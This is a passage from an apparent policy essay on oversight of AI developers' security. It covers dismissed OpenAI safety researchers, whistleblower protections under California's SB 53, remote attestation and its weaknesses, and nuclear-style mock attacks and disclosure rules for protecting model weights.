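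The three gave different accounts of their dismissals. Korbak said the company blamed how he had communicated with METR, and answered that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the reason was access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had granted for recruiting and Wang had asked IT staff to remove. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

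An outsider cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but one that wanted to discourage awkward conversations with a reviewer would give much the same reasons. Either way, colleagues who work with outside evaluators may now be more careful about what they say, and reviewers rely on them to learn which records to request.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, even when the company has invited them in. An employee who told METR about a danger would therefore have a weaker claim under SB 53 than one who told the attorney general, though another California whistleblower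 law might still apply.

In other ways SB 53 is at least as strong as the law that protects nuclear workers. It puts the same burden of proof on the employer, and a judge asked to suspend an employee's punishment must also consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from speaking up.

### A testing framework the government will not release

Lawfare reported in October 2026 that a June executive order had called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose information about the framework.

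There are good reasons to keep the exact test questions secret. Developers who knew them could train a model to pass, and questions about weapons might be dangerous in themselves. But these reasons don't justify withholding the rules of the process, such as who does the testing, which risks they test for and what happens if a model does badly. The public needs those rules to judge whether a tested model is any safer than an untested one. The NRC withholds the scenarios for its mock attacks, but it at least publishes the procedure for them and a general description of the DBT.

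### What hardware can prove

Cryptography may eventually let outsiders check some claims without relying on a reviewer. In remote attestation, a chip computes a hash, a short code derived from the software a server has loaded, and signs it with a key built into the chip. A remote user compares this hash with the one for a published program. If the two match, and nobody has stolen the key, the server is running that program.

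Apple has used this since 2024 for some AI requests from its phones, which send data only to servers that can prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. That demonstrates the method for a service that answers users' questions, but proving how a developer protects its weights across an entire training system is much harder. Researchers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise were scheduled to discuss one approach at NIST's July workshop, which combines protected areas inside chips with attestation by several parties.

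Even perfect attestation would establish only what a particular machine was running, not whether the software had flaws or whether somebody had a copy of the weights on a laptop. The attestation keys are also vulnerable. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted them from modern Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the developer or its data centre operator has. Someone who distrusts the company that owns the machines therefore cannot yet rely on attestation.

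### Which nuclear methods would work

A published standard would work better for AI than for nuclear power, because hackers can learn through repeated attempts which attacks a company can stop, even if that is kept secret. California could require each large developer to say which RAND security level it aims for and when an outsider last checked its security.

Publishing a list of companies by security level would show thieves which are the weakest. A regulator could avoid this by setting a minimum level for every company and publishing only whether each one met it. A company that failed would have a short period to correct its faults before the result was published.

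Mock attacks also work well for AI developers, and in some ways they are easier to run on software than at a power plant. Nobody has to simulate gunfire or post a second set of guards, and the testers can attack the real system without warning. But the results go out of date quickly. Suppose a developer changes its software 200 times a year, and each change has a 1 percent chance of opening a new route to the weights. Even if an annual test found every route and the developer closed them all, the chance that no new one had appeared a year later would be only 13 percent (0.99²⁰⁰). With monthly tests, the chance would be about 84 percent just before the next test. With the NRC's three-year cycle, it would be less than 1 percent.

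The tests should include suppliers' software, since that is how Cathedral got in. Afterwards the company could publish the level of attacker the testers imitated, whether they reached the weights or the training methods, whether staff noticed, and how long the repair took. None of this would reveal the testers' route to a thief, and it would preserve the kind of record of wins and losses that the NRC is giving up. No test can confirm level 5, though, because nobody will spend a billion dollars on one. Claims of security against the strongest states will have to rely on design and expert judgement.

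Cleared reviewers already examine AI companies, but only with the companies' permission. METR's reviews meet several of the conditions for a trustworthy reviewer, such as skill and openness about redactions. They lack the most important protection, a right of access that the company cannot withdraw after an unwelcome report. A state or federal law could provide that right and let the reviewer choose which systems and what period to examine.

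Disclosure after repair is already common for software, and it suits AI developers because they can often correct a flaw in days. It is harder when the flaw is in a supplier's product, because other customers may still be using it. Anthropic disabled the software that Cathedral had exploited until the suppliers confirmed they had repaired it. A fixed deadline would keep a slow supplier from delaying disclosure indefinitely.

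A nuclear plant can restore its security by repairing a fence, but an AI developer whose model weights have been stolen cannot undo the theft by fixing its network. Other companies and the government would need time to prepare for the model's misuse, so the developer should tell a regulator about the theft at once, before it has finished the repair. The EU's five-day rule comes close to this, and California could match it by removing the condition that somebody must first be hurt.

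Protected reporting needs only a small change. If California added approved outside evaluators to the list of people employees may tell, employees could answer a reviewer's questions without first working out whether it would be safer to tell the attorney general instead. The law would still have to let companies punish employees who send technical secrets to people not on the list.

At a nuclear power plant, the other methods depend on the NRC's power to order a licensee to correct a weakness and to return to check that it has. This method does not transfer to the oversight of AI developers. A reviewer such as METR can publish its findings but cannot make a developer act on them. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework but cannot order it to write a stronger one.
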